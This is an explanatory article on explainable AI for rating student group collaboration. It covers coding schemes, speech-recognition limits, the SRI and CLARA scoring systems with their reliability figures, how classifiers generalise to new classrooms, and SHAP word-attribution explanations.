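# Explainable AI assessment of student collaboration, and the part teachers and learners play in designing its measures

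## What is being assessed, and who needs an explanation

Collaboration assessment means judging how well a group works together, or how a member contributes to it, rather than what the group produces. Teachers have long done some of this by walking round the room and listening. Software can now do some of it too, by taking a recording, transcript or log of what a group did and returning a number or a label. Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people understandable reasons for such outputs. It becomes relevant to collaboration assessment when someone who has received a rating asks where it came from.

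In a hypothetical class, four seventh-graders spend half an hour designing a water filter while a tablet records them. Two of them argue for most of the session about whether the sand or the gravel should go on top. A third writes down the measurements and hardly speaks, and the fourth keeps translating the argument into Spanish for him. Their filter works, but the next morning the class dashboard shows a collaboration rating of 2 out of 5. They ask their teacher why, but the teacher doesn't know either, having spent most of that half hour at other tables.

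Schools have educational and political reasons to want such a rating. In *Assessment During Collaborative Learning*, a primer for teachers from the education nonprofit Digital Promise, Fusco, DiMaria and colleagues cite research by Brigid Barron in which groups of high-performing students often failed at a problem when they did not collaborate. The groups that succeeded generally took time over each member's ideas. If working together is a skill, students need feedback on it as they do on algebra. More than half of US states have also adopted a "Portrait of a Graduate", a statement of what students should be able to do when they leave school, and collaboration is among the skills listed most often. In NASBE's *Turning Graduate Portraits into Pathways*, an article for state boards of education, Laura Slover of ETS, the testing organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL, reports that 83% of educators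 say their schools emphasise such skills while only 24% have tools to measure them. ETS develops such tools, so it has an interest in the gap, but most teachers would find the gap plausible.

Time is part of the difficulty, since a teacher with 28 students in seven groups has about four minutes for each group in a half-hour task. Fusco and colleagues suggest using checklists, short visits and exit tickets (a few written lines at the end of the lesson) to learn about what the teacher misses. They also note that group work is in one respect easier to follow than solitary work, because students have to say what they think. The tablet is there to capture the large share of this talk that the teacher doesn't hear.

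Assessing collaboration differs from marking an essay. A second marker can read the same essay, and the student can point to a paragraph that the first marker misread. Talk disappears unless someone records it, and an audio recording leaves out actions such as pointing or pouring sand. A rating can also describe either a student or the group. The primer separates what each student learned, each student's collaborative skills, the understanding that the group built together, the group's own skills, how it managed its work, and what it made. A single score can hide these distinctions. The primer adds that schools award diplomas to individuals, and that students and parents sometimes find grades for joint work confusing or disappointing.

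A group can build a working filter even if one student does all the work or a fast student shuts the others out, so the filter alone is not enough to judge how well they collaborated. Similarly, Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) argue in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* that data on physics students' final answers alone cannot validly represent their problem-solving ability, because much of that ability lies in the steps before the answer.

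### From "respect" to a number

Testing specialists use the word "construct" for a quality that an assessment aims to capture, such as "respectful collaboration". Nobody can see a construct directly, so assessors look for behaviour that can "provide evidence of a particular construct", as the ETS researcher Teresa Ober put it in The 74's *Creating Communicators and Critical Thinkers*. A coding scheme lists and defines those behaviours so that people or models can label what students say and do, for example as "interrupts" or "restates a teammate's idea". A measure, or metric, is the rule that turns the labelled behaviour into a number or a label for the construct. The group's 2 came from steps like these, and the students could dispute any of them. They might accept that they interrupted each other but deny that interrupting is disrespectful.

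A serious attempt to define collaboration shows how much room there is for dispute. Carnegie Foundation and ETS's *Skills Progressions* (2026) defines it, in outline, as the ability to work toward shared goals by communicating well, coordinating the group's effort to bring in diverse perspectives, and looking after relationships. It divides collaboration into three subskills and then into 17 strands, each described at four levels called "Exploring", "Analyzing", "Integrating" and "Extending". In the strand on respect, a student shows respect at the first level by participating, at the second by letting others talk one at a time, at the third by valuing others' ideas, for example by using them, and at the fourth by listening actively and trying to use different perspectives to advance the group's goals.

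In the argument about the sand, the two students talked over each other, which falls short of the second level, but each also took up the other's points and changed the design because of them, which looks like the third. A strict rater and a generous one could place the same half hour a level or more apart without either misreading the text. Other strands are even harder for a machine to assess. A microphone can't pick up, for example, whether a student "understands their own communication preferences". Restating a teammate's idea counts under more than one strand, which the document marks as intentional, so a program that simply added up the strands would credit it more than once.

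The progressions were never a scoring tool, so none of this is a flaw in them. Liu, Liu and Slover (2026), in *Transforming Broad Competencies Into Evidence of Learning*, write that the progressions are too comprehensive to be used for scoring "without thoughtful translation", and that they do not require students to show a skill through specific behaviours. A coding scheme has to name specific behaviours, so whoever writes it decides how to score the filter group's argument.

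The purpose of a rating matters as much as its content. Formative assessment guides learning while it is happening, and summative assessment grades or certifies it. If the group's 2 is formative, it gives the teacher a reason to meet with the group and need never be entered in the gradebook. If it goes on a transcript, college admissions offices will see it for all four students. Kieser and colleagues consider explanation essential in high-stakes uses, where a decision can change a student's path. In low-stakes uses, the reason for explanation is more practical, because a group cannot act on a 2 alone.

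### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

Writers on AI use these three words loosely, often as synonyms. Kieser and colleagues warn of this confusion in their chapter, but they confused the terms themselves. In footnotes added after publication, they correct a definition they had attached to the wrong term and concede that they had inverted the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's taxonomy. The example of the filter group makes the differences easier to remember.

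Transparency means disclosing that a system is in use, what data it takes, what it measures and how well it performs. In *Explainable AI in education*, a report for the European Commission's digital education network, Bellas, Ooge and colleagues (2025) ask developers to disclose the data, the model, the development process, the outcomes with their confidence levels and limits, and the purpose. For the four students, a notice might state that the tablet records only sound, that the speech recogniser handles only English, and that the ratings match those of trained human raters in, say, four cases out of five. The notice is useful, and the line about English should make the group doubt its rating. However, the notice applies to every group in the school and does not explain why this one got a 2.

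Explainability is the ability to give a person understandable reasons for a particular output. Here the teacher could read out that the transcript contained 14 interruptions, that one member spoke for 4% of the time and that the group asked only two questions. The students can check this against their own memory, and the fourth student immediately says that she asked at least five more questions in Spanish.

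A model is interpretable if a person can follow the actual steps it takes from evidence to score. Suppose the rule is a short points table: start at 5, then take off one point for more than ten interruptions, one if any member speaks for less than 5% of the time, and one for fewer than three questions. The students can redo the sum and see that the rating would have been a 3 if the software had transcribed a single Spanish question. Kieser and colleagues, after Lipton, call this property "simulatability", meaning that a user can think along with the model. Being able to follow a rule does not make it a good one, and the students may well think that a penalty for interrupting is silly.

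Many current systems have no such table. They use models with far too many numerical parameters for anyone to trace, so another method has to supply a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output produced after the fact. Either kind of system could produce the same sentence about interruptions and questions. The sentence describes how the score was calculated if the system uses the points table, but with an opaque model it is a reconstruction that may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect what really produced the score. The students cannot tell which kind of explanation they have been given by reading it.

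Bellas and colleagues add a fourth term, understandability, for whether the intended audience can make sense of an explanation. This is a sensible addition because the audience in this field is often twelve years old. Bellas and colleagues want explanations to use plain words, give a practical next step, state any uncertainty, and name someone to contact.

### Who asks, and what for

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis on explanation methods for educational models, groups the research by three motives: letting people audit a model's mistakes, building trust among students and teachers, and designing help for particular students. Different people have these motives, and an explanation that helps one person can be useless to another.

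Students ask for an explanation to contest the rating or to do better next time. To contest it, they need to know which moments counted as evidence and under what label. To improve, they need to know what they could change, which may be different, since the factor that most affects a score can be one they can't control, such as a noisy room. Bortolaso (2025), in *Explainable AI in Education*, a summary of the European report, describes the benefit to students as support for planning and reflection on their own learning, which covers improvement but not dispute. Kieser and colleagues go further and argue that students should be able to see and modify the picture a system has built of them. In the invented case, the girl who translated would then get her questions counted.

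High overall accuracy is not enough for a teacher to decide whether to rely on a particular rating. Kieser and colleagues illustrate this with made-up figures for a system that predicts who will fail a physics exam. Its predictions are correct for 93% of 1,000 students, yet only 30 of the 80 students it flags as likely to fail do so, and it misses 20 of the 50 who fail. A teacher looking at one flagged student needs to know how sure the system is about that student. The same problem can arise with collaboration wherever low ratings are rare, since most of the groups rated 2 could be rated wrongly even if the system's overall accuracy were excellent. Reasons for a rating help the teacher check it against what she knows, for instance that two of the four students speak Spanish together. They should sometimes lower her trust, so "building trust" is an odd goal for an explanation. She also has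 to answer to the students and their parents for using the tool at all.

Developers want explanations that help them find faults in a model. These can be technical and cover thousands of cases at once, since developers are looking for patterns, such as lower scores for every group sitting near the ventilation fan. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), an article on AI explanations in general, developers use them to debug models, choose input features and improve training data.

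The school, district or ministry has to justify its use of the system to parents and its own board, and in some places also to meet legal duties. It needs documents that hold for all groups over a year. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* warns that this demand for formality can conflict with the simplicity that end users want. One remedy, from Bellas and colleagues, is to offer explanations in tiers, with a short version first and consistent detail on request. Tiers work well when people differ in expertise, but they help less when people have different questions, and the four students are asking about one half hour on Monday.

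### In use and planned in 2026

Two American projects show how close AI assessment of collaboration is to ordinary schools. The Mastery Transcript Consortium is a network of about 400 public and private schools whose transcripts record progress in academic subjects and skills such as collaboration instead of A–F grades. It became part of ETS in May 2024. On 23 July 2026, ETS (2026) announced the consortium's sale to Legend.org, which uses AI to analyse students' writing, projects and presentations against rubrics and now operates as Mastery.org.

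Schools already use the transcript for summative purposes. In *A New Chapter for Mastery.org*, the new owners' letter to schools, Sornson and Rasmussen report that universities have admitted almost 3,000 students with one. AI ratings of collaboration for these schools are still only planned. In The 74's *The schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades* (September 2026), Matt Sornson, Legend's co-founder, describes software that makes a "first pass" over student work using the teacher's rubric, before the teacher chooses the final grade. The consortium's founder, Scott Looney, expects the tools to be "highly accurate" and told The 74 that one campus of the school he heads would try them when they arrive. Other members had not said what they would do.

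Sornson said the software would judge communication from recorded presentations, by tone of voice, posture and eye contact. Sornson was less specific about collaboration, saying only that the tools will use indicators that educators and researchers are still working out. That missing detail matters because the platform takes in finished work, and a photograph of the water filter doesn't show the argument about the sand. A first pass at assessing collaboration would need a recording of the group or the students' own accounts of what happened.

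The second project, Skills for the Future, is a joint effort by ETS and the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, and it produced the skills progressions. ETS's *Missouri Joins Growing National Effort to Measure Durable Skills* (2026), a May press release, reports that the pilots included more than 8,000 students in 35 schools and that Missouri was the sixth state to join. Students upload evidence of their skills and educators assess it. North Carolina's pilot opened in September 2025 with training for 84 educators from four districts, who started with collaboration. According to the North Carolina Department of Public Instruction's *Skills for the Future Pilot Launches in NC*, educators give the students feedback. Missouri's pilot will add "technology-enabled preliminary reviews", which ETS does not explain. A few schools were trying out prototype tests of collaboration in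 2026, and ETS hoped to offer assessments more widely by the autumn.

The progressions do not yet cover students the age of the filter group. On 14 May 2026 ETS (2026) announced a grant from the Overdeck Family Foundation to extend them down to grades 6 to 8, beginning with collaboration. The grant will pay for a classroom pilot and six short group tasks, designed with middle-school teachers and including AI features that capture collaborative behaviour. ETS also plans scoring guidance for humans and AI and a prototype record of each student's collaboration skills. It lists a "validated" progression among the intended results. Carnegie Foundation and ETS call the existing progressions "a foundation for exploration, not a finished product".

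The two projects may yet be used together in the classroom. Sornson told The 74 that schools will be able to have work measured against any standards they choose, and the article's examples include the ETS and Carnegie progressions. If a school loads these in without the translation that Liu and colleagues call for, the model determines which behaviours count as respect, and teachers would have no written rule to show four students who want to know why they got a 2.

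## How group talk becomes a collaboration score

Software turns half an hour of talk into a score in stages. It records the group, works out who spoke when, transcribes the speech, labels the transcript according to a coding scheme, adds up the labels and converts the totals into a score. At every stage, somebody has chosen which information to discard.

In 2022, Southwell, Pugh and colleagues tested speech recognisers on American middle-school students who were learning to program and wire sensors. Their paper, *Challenges and Feasibility of Automatic Speech Recognition for Modeling Student Collaborative Discourse*, includes an exchange between three students putting together a program. One says to start with "the show number" and soon afterwards to get rid of it. Another objects, "don't don't do that". The third asks whether to put something "in there", and the other two answer "yeah" and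 "yes". Somebody also mentions eating a taco. The exchange takes 13 turns.

### From the table to the transcript

The researchers placed one microphone, costing about $100, on each table. Headsets would have given cleaner sound, but they cost more, and the researchers worried that wearing them would feel intrusive and even impede collaboration. A tabletop microphone mixes all the voices into one track, along with those of nearby groups. It also records the words "put this in this thing" but not what "this" refers to. The researchers took five-minute samples from the group work and excluded any with fewer than 20 words, so a group that worked in near silence could drop out of the study.

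The next stage is to establish who said what. Southwell and colleagues had people mark the start, end and speaker of every turn, using video to help. A product for schools has to do this automatically, and students' turns are often too short for that. Chrzan, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Speaker Identification in Classroom Environments*, tested a system on eight maths classes. It compared each turn with voice samples that students had recorded at the start of the year, and added a language model's guesses from the transcript. For example, if the teacher has just asked Jason a question, the next speaker is probably Jason. The system distinguished teachers from students 99.3% of the time, but it named the right student for only 50.3% of student turns. It named the right student for 41% of turns lasting a second or less, which made up half of the student turns.

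These were whole classes of 15 to 35 students, and a group of four would leave far fewer possible speakers for each turn. Even two annotators with the video, the seating chart and the class list could confidently name the speaker of only two-thirds of the turns. Any statement such as "one member spoke for 4% of the time" depends on identifying who spoke.

Software must also detect where one turn stops and the next begins. Venkatesha, Bradford and Blanchard (2025), in *Dude, where's my utterance?*, compared how people and Google's software divided up the talk in recordings of ten groups of three working out the weights of blocks with a balance scale. People found 2,482 utterances, while Google's software found 1,824 because it joined neighbouring ones. When the software joins a question to the "yes" that follows, the answer no longer counts as a separate contribution, and one student may get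 the credit for both.

Researchers usually judge a transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words in a human transcript. A perfect transcript scores 0. The three commercial recognisers that Southwell and colleagues tested scored between .84 and .95, and most of the errors were deletions. Google's did best, yet it returned nothing for about 39% of turns. In the exchange about the program, it turned "get rid of the show number" into "get rid of the sheriff" and left out six of the 13 turns, including the question about where to put something and both answers.

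### From words to labels

The coding scheme for this exchange has three labels: constructing shared knowledge, negotiating and coordinating, and maintaining team function. Four of the 13 turns ("just okay", "yes", "yeah" and "yes") are labeled as negotiation. Google's transcript includes only the first, as "just". Even if every surviving turn kept its label, negotiation would fall from 31% of the group's turns to 14%, because people usually agree in one short word, which transcription can miss.

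Southwell and colleagues found that recognition errors affected the labels less than they affected the wording. This is encouraging, since a garbled sentence can still be recognisable as a suggestion. But they calculated this only for turns where the recogniser had returned some text, so the result excludes the missing answers.

Labelling talk is difficult even when the transcript is accurate. In *When Youth Enter The Chat*, Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 label middle-school maths talk from transcripts that people had corrected. They gave it a definition of each label, with three examples and three non-examples, and compared its labels with those of current and former teachers and other educators. They measured agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of true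 cases it finds). GPT-5.1 scored .947 for questions and .817 for off-task talk, but .631 for suggesting a next step and .473 for disagreeing. A measure of collaboration needs to capture disagreement, but by the educators' standard, more than half of the disagreements GPT-5.1 marked were wrong, and it missed more than half of the real ones.

The educators' labels were also imperfect. The score for questions rose by .23 after the researchers corrected inconsistencies in them. Students can also disagree with labels that adults accept. Ximena, an eighth-grader struggling with a division problem, said that maths made her angry, and the model labelled this as off-task. When a researcher later showed her the clip, she said she had been talking about maths, "but not in a good way".

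Schemes with more labels are harder for a model to apply. In *Modeling Collaborative Problem Solving Dynamics from Group Discourse* (2025), nine models sorted talk into ten collaborative behaviours. BERT, an older and much smaller language model than GPT-5.1, was the most accurate, choosing the right behaviour 51% of the time. A designer can improve accuracy by merging labels, but the feedback is then less informative for students.

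### Adding up the labels

Someone then has to decide what to count, for whom and over what stretch of time. Kim and Min use the remark in the title of *Beyond “That’s a Good Idea”* to show why this is difficult. A student might say it after the group has compared the evidence, or after one member has guessed and everyone wants to move on. A tally of agreements gives both groups the same credit. Kim and Min instead analyse sequences of dialogue from a game in which teams of middle-school students investigate why fish are falling ill. Some sequences showed superficial negotiation and others real use of evidence, and these patterns were associated with differences in what the groups learned.

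Most systems do count, however, and a set of models from the research institute SRI International is a clear example. Som, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Assess Student Group Collaboration*, used video and audio of 15 groups from five middle schools working on science tasks. People watched the recordings and labelled 117 tasks by hand; the models had no part in recording, transcribing or labelling. Three coders gave each student one of seven role codes for every minute, and one coder marked 23 kinds of individual behaviour as they occurred. The three coders also rated the group's work on each task at one of five levels, from "Effective" down through "Satisfactory", "Progressing" and "Needs Improvement" to "Working Independently". The majority rating was treated as the correct answer, which the models had to predict.

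The model's input was a histogram, in this case a list of how often each code occurred, divided by the total number of codes. Suppose that a coder watches ten minutes of the water-filter group from the hypothetical class and uses only three roles. The two students who argue each lead for eight minutes and follow for two. The student who writes down measurements follows for all ten. The fourth follows for four minutes and translates for six, which the coder, who speaks no Spanish, marks as off task. That makes 40 codes:

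- leading: 8 + 8 = 16, or .40
- following: 2 + 2 + 10 + 4 = 18, or .45
- off task: 6, or .15

The classifier receives only the three numbers .40, .45 and .15. A second group could produce the same numbers if its four members each led for four minutes, two of them followed for five minutes and drifted off task for one, and the other two followed for four and drifted for two. The totals are again 16, 18 and 6, so the classifier must give both groups the same rating, although two students ran the first group and everyone took a turn in the second. The histogram also omits the order of events, and it hides the length of the task because dividing by the total makes a ten-minute session look like a thirty-minute one. Som and colleagues removed length deliberately, so that they could compare quick groups with slow ones. Separate histograms for each student would have preserved the difference between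 the two groups, but they would also have given the model more to learn from very few examples.

The classifier was a neural network with about half a million adjustable parameters, but it had at most 351 examples to learn from (117 tasks, each coded by three people). Most were in the middle of the scale, so the network tended to answer "Progressing". The researchers used two remedies. First, they multiplied the penalty for a wrong answer by 1 + *w*, where *w* is the number of levels by which the answer missed, so a miss by one level doubled the penalty and a miss by two levels tripled it. Second, they created additional examples of each level by blending two real histograms, for instance three quarters of an "Effective" one with one quarter of a "Satisfactory" one.

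When coders worked from video with sound, the best model that used only role codes reached an F1 of about 87 out of 100, averaged over the levels and weighted by how common each was. Behaviour codes alone gave about 85. When coders worked from silent video, the score for roles fell to about 79. These scores are good but somewhat inflated, because for each test the researchers kept the version of the network that made the smallest error on the test group itself. All the "Effective" examples with sound came from one group, which the researchers never used for testing, so nobody knows whether the model could recognise effective collaboration in a group it had not seen.

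The coders' agreement matters too, because the model learned from their ratings. In *Automated Collaboration Assessment Using Behavioral Analytics* (Alozie and Dhamija, 2021), an online presentation of the project, Nonye Alozie recalled that the raters agreed more than 90% of the time but that their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only around .6. If nearly every group is "Progressing", two raters who choose that rating by default will almost always agree, even if they notice nothing about the groups. Alozie also explained that the rubric drew on research into teamwork, including military teamwork, and that the students were volunteers who worked in a quiet setting.

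### CLARA: seven scores from a language model

A large language model can score a group's talk without a histogram. CLARA, a dashboard from Northwestern University, sends each group's audio to Google's speech recogniser. After the session, it gives the finished transcript to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, along with definitions of seven dimensions of collaboration. For each dimension, the model returns a score from 0 to 100, a short written analysis explaining the score, and excerpts from the transcript as evidence (Xie, Anderson and colleagues, *CLARA*, 2026). A teacher or student can click from the analysis to the relevant part of the transcript and dispute the interpretation.

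The seven dimensions, which come from earlier work by Marcelo Worsley and others, all begin with C:

- Climate is the emotional side of working together.
- Communication is how much information members share, and how good it is.
- Compatibility is how well their working styles fit.
- Conflict is how they handle contentious moments.
- Context is the who, why and where of the collaboration.
- Contribution is what each person brings.
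- Constructive covers the group's goals and its progress toward them.

In this design, the model labels the talk, adds up the labels and scores the collaboration in a single response. Nobody specifies how many points to deduct for interruptions, so students cannot redo the calculation. The model can take account of order and context, which a histogram cannot, and can count the same remark differently in different conversations. But it is harder to find the designers' choices, which are in the one-line definitions, the choice of model and the request for a number out of 100. The written analysis may not reflect what produced the number.

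CLARA also uses the transcript to map the ideas in the discussion, with links such as "supports" and "challenges", and provides a chat agent that answers questions about one or many sessions. The agent can search the maps and assessments as well as the transcripts. This helps with questions such as which groups communicated well, because students rarely use the word "communication" in their discussions. On questions of this type, the share of relevant discussions that appeared in the top five search results rose from 37% with transcripts alone to 74% with all three sources.

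Four raters with backgrounds in education also scored the full agent's answers higher than those of a version limited to transcripts, at 4.24 against 3.67 on a five-point scale. They found the full agent's answers deeper and better grounded in evidence, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Such an agent builds on GPT-4.1's earlier judgements, so its answers can repeat a mistaken assessment and attach a citation to it.

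### Agreement with experts

Xie and colleagues tested the scores by asking education researchers to assess ten discussions in the same format. Four started, but the team excluded one after a calibration check, which left two or three experts for each discussion. To measure their agreement, the team used Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for missing ratings:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

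For numerical scores, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same discussion. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores across all discussions. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement. An alpha of 0 means the raters agree no more than they would if their scores were randomly shuffled, and a negative alpha means they agree less than that.

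Suppose two raters score three discussions 40 and 50, 60 and 70, and 80 and 70. They are always ten points apart, so the observed disagreement is 100. The expected disagreement across all six scores is about 433, and alpha is 1 − 100/433, or .77. If the scores are instead 70 and 80, 80 and 70, and 70 and 80, the raters are still ten points apart, but the expected disagreement is only 60 and alpha is −.67. Alpha falls because the discussions are now so alike that the ten-point gap outweighs any difference between them.

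Among the human experts, CLARA's overall alpha was .637, with a 95% confidence interval from .452 to .760. With the model added as another rater, it was .639. The separate dimensions varied a great deal:

| Dimension | Alpha, experts only | Alpha, experts and model | Average gap between experts (points) | Average gap between experts and model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | .300 | .412 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
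| Communication | .525 | .462 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Compatibility | −.085 | .048 | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| Conflict | .731 | .673 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Context | .112 | .159 | 20.0 | 13.5 |
| Contribution | .567 | .472 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| Constructive | .465 | .513 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| All seven | .637 | .639 | 10.3 | 8.8 |

The overall reliability figure is higher than the figures for six of the seven dimensions. This can happen because the pooled calculation also counts experts' agreement that some dimensions score lower than others. They gave conflict an average of 47 and compatibility an average of 77, and a rater who knew only those averages would already look fairly reliable. A teacher who wants to know whether one group was more compatible than another needs the compatibility figure, which is slightly worse than chance.

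Xie and colleagues conclude correctly that the model's scores fall within the range of human variability, but that range is wide where the experts disagree. Two experts differed by an average of 20 points on context, so a model's score could be far from both of theirs and still fall within the range. The model's scores also stayed closer to the middle of the scale. Its compatibility scores had a standard deviation of 5.5, compared with 11.4 for the experts. Scores near the average are seldom far from anyone else's, but they are also unlikely to single out the group that most needs help. The gap between the experts and the model may also look small because the researchers report it as the distance from the experts' mean, which is easier to match than one expert's score.

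Even if the model's scores closely matched the experts' ratings, they might not measure collaboration. The model and the experts worked from the same transcript, so if the speech recogniser had dropped a student's one-word answers, both would have scored the group without them and could still have agreed perfectly. The study also did not compare the scores with anything outside the ratings, such as what the groups learned or what their members thought of the session. A score should have some evidence of this kind behind it before it is called valid. The experts largely agree on conflict, so a model that matches their ratings of it has at least picked up a distinction that trained people can make. For compatibility and context, the study gives no sign that the experts shared a judgement for the model to match.

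The written analyses matter as much as the numbers, since they are what a student would read. The team had another language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, rate how similar they were, in pairs, on a scale of 1 to 5. Pairs by two experts averaged 3.50 for identifying the same behaviour and reaching similar conclusions, and pairs by an expert and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.43. The averages for drawing on similar moments in the discussion were 2.82 and 2.65, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

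Agreement on evidence was low between the experts too. Two trained people who assess the same discussion often point to different parts of it, so a student who asks which moment led to a score may get a different answer from each. On communication, GPT-4.1 ranked the groups much as the experts did (a correlation of .76), but when it explained its scores, its accounts of what the students had done matched the experts' accounts significantly less well than those matched each other.

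OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4.1 with newer models, which may well write better analyses. But the experts disagree about compatibility, and until they agree, nobody can use their ratings to show that a newer model scores it better. Xie and colleagues describe the assessments as "scaffolds" for students and teachers to react to and argue with, and the evidence supports that use much better than it would support grading.

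### Automatic transcripts and new classrooms

A system that works in the classrooms where it was developed may fail with another class doing a different project. *Generalizable AI Models for Classifying Student Collaborative Discourse in Classrooms*, a paper presented at the American Educational Research Association's meeting in April 2026, tested this with models that detect community agreements, the norms for working together that a class adopts with its teacher. The models looked for three agreements in what students said: being respectful, moving thinking forward, and being committed to the community. They did well in the classrooms where they had been trained but poorly in others, unless the researchers changed the training. They also did worse with automatic transcripts.

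In *Improving the Generalizability of Models of Collaborative Discourse*, Chandler, Raju and colleagues give detailed figures for the same five settings. They trained their models on 91 recordings from the sensor unit, where the exchange about the program took place. They then tested the models on two other middle-school units, one about moderating online games and one about model self-driving cars, and on university students working remotely.

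Their measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It gives the probability that a model will rank a random utterance that shows the behaviour above a random one that doesn't, so .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table averages their results over the three agreements for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that they trained in two ways:

| Classrooms | Transcript | Ordinary training | Training with varied wording |
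|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor unit (training) | Human | .75 | .72 |
| Sensor unit (training) | Automatic | .68 | .64 |
| Game moderation (new) | Human | .64 | .72 |
| Game moderation (new) | Automatic | .55 | .58 |
| Self-driving cars (new) | Human | .69 | .73 |
| Self-driving cars (new) | Automatic | .59 | .61 |

The model with ordinary training relied heavily on words from the sensor unit, such as "navigator", "download" and "attach", when making decisions about thinking and community. Those words are little use in a lesson about moderating games. The model detected respect almost as well in the new classrooms, at least from human transcripts, presumably because students thank and encourage each other in much the same words whatever they are building. To make the model less dependent on vocabulary, Chandler and colleagues added copies of the training sentences with a word replaced by a similar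 one, such as "detectors" for "sensors". The model then performed slightly worse in its original classrooms but, with human transcripts, did as well in the new classrooms as in the original ones.

Schools will not have human transcripts, though. The automatic transcripts came from Whisper, OpenAI's open-source speech recogniser, which had word error rates of 64% to 69% in the three middle-school units. With these transcripts, even the better model fell to .58 and .61 in the new classrooms. Given one utterance that showed the behaviour and one that didn't, it would pick the right one about six times in ten. Varying the training vocabulary had largely prepared the model for a new curriculum, but not for automatic transcripts of a noisy classroom.

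Results from the university students, who wore headsets, are consistent with this. The same model, trained on data from children wiring sensors, reached .75 for community and .79 for thinking when the students played a Minecraft programming game. It reached only about .63 on a physics game, so headsets don't fully explain the results. The students were also adults, whose speech is easier to recognise automatically.

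Venkatesha and colleagues found a milder loss in their recordings of the balance-scale task. Their average AUROC was .744 when people transcribed the speech and divided it into utterances, and .679 when Google's software did both. The drop removes about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing, though they call the two results comparable. Most of the drop came from the transcription. The average was .698 with Google's words and human divisions, and .740 with human words and Google's divisions.

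Chandler and colleagues also tried giving a language model instructions and five examples instead of training it, which would save schools from having to label data. This did barely better than guessing. However, they used Mistral 7B, a small and now old model, because privacy rules kept them from sending student data to larger commercial ones. GPT-5.1's better results with maths talk suggest that the method can work better than this, but people had produced or corrected those transcripts.

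A tool that reports only totals for a whole class can tolerate some mislabelling, because random errors in both directions partly cancel out over hundreds of utterances. Missing words do not cancel out, however, and in the recordings that Southwell and colleagues studied, speech recognisers deleted a larger share of the words in shorter turns. A longer recording would therefore still undercount students who mostly give short replies such as "yeah".

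## Ways of explaining a collaboration score

Even with a perfect transcript, the water-filter group would want to know why it got a 2. Developers can explain a score in three main ways. They can calculate how much each word or behaviour raised or lowered the score, have a language model write out reasons, or build the scoring from steps that a teacher can check and redo.

### Dividing a score among words

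In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way for people to divide what they have earned together. Imagine the members joining the team one at a time, and note how much each arrival adds to the total. Each member's share is the average of these additions over every possible order of arrival. SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies the idea to models. The words in a remark are the team, and the model's output is what they have earned. The method needs only a trained model and a remark, and it returns one number, a Shapley value, for each word:

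φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of words, and the sum runs over every set of words *S* that leaves out word *i*. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the words in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*. The term v(S) is the model's output when it receives only the words in *S*, so the second bracket is the change in output when word *i* is added.

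Suppose one of the four students asks "Why not gravel?" and a classifier gives a probability of .90 that this is negotiation. Blanking out words gives the other values, all invented:

| Words the model receives | Probability of "negotiation" |
|---|---|
| none | .10 |
| why | .40 |
| not | .20 |
| gravel | .10 |
| why, not | .70 |
| why, gravel | .50 |
| not, gravel | .30 |
| why, not, gravel | .90 |

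Adding the words in the order "why", "not", "gravel" raises the model's score for the label by .30, .30 and .20. In the order "gravel", "not", "why", the increases are 0, .20 and .60. The average increase over all six orders is .45 for "why", .25 for "not" and .10 for "gravel". These averages add up to .80, the difference between the scores for the full remark and a blank one. A negative average would mean that adding the word lowered the score on average.

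Exact values for three words require eight runs of the model, but twenty words would require more than a million, so in practice SHAP software approximates them. Some runs use fragments that students rarely say, such as "why gravel", so the explanation depends on how the model handles odd input. Even exact values would describe only the model, so the .45 for "why" doesn't show that asking why is a form of negotiation.

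Wong, Bulathwela and Cukurova (2025), in *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP*, tried the method on real talk between students who were working out together how wide a road must be for vehicles to use safely. The students had a script, a set of instructions for collaborating. One BERT model sorted their remarks into ten social and cognitive behaviours, and another sorted them into three emotional states. The researchers then ran SHAP on remarks that the models had not trained on, averaged each word's values, and listed the 20 words with the largest averages, positive or negative, for each label.

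They examined the three behaviours that the first model recognised best, with F1 scores above .6, and all three emotional states:

| Label | Test remarks | F1 | Strongest words in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building shared understanding | 245 | .624 | compare, therefore, radius |
| Using the script | 318 | .698 | derive, hypothesis, topics |
| Regulating the script | 172 | .624 | 02, ten |
| Neutral | 114 | .878 | none in the top 20 |
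| Negative | 184 | .914 | huh, wah, uh |
| Positive | 8 | .400 | congratulations, great, together |

The other seven behaviours had F1 scores between 0 and .452.

Some of the words listed for "building shared understanding" came from the question the students were answering. The question uses "radius" six times, "diagram" three times and "wheelbase" twice, and none of these words appears in the script. Wong and colleagues consider this meaningful because students who are building a shared understanding of a problem will use its terms. They will, but so will a student who announces the radius and ignores everyone else. The list shows that the model could separate talk about the road from talk about the instructions, which is much easier than recognising shared understanding. It also suggests that the model would do poorly on a new problem, much as Chandler and colleagues' models did when they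 relied on words from the sensor unit.

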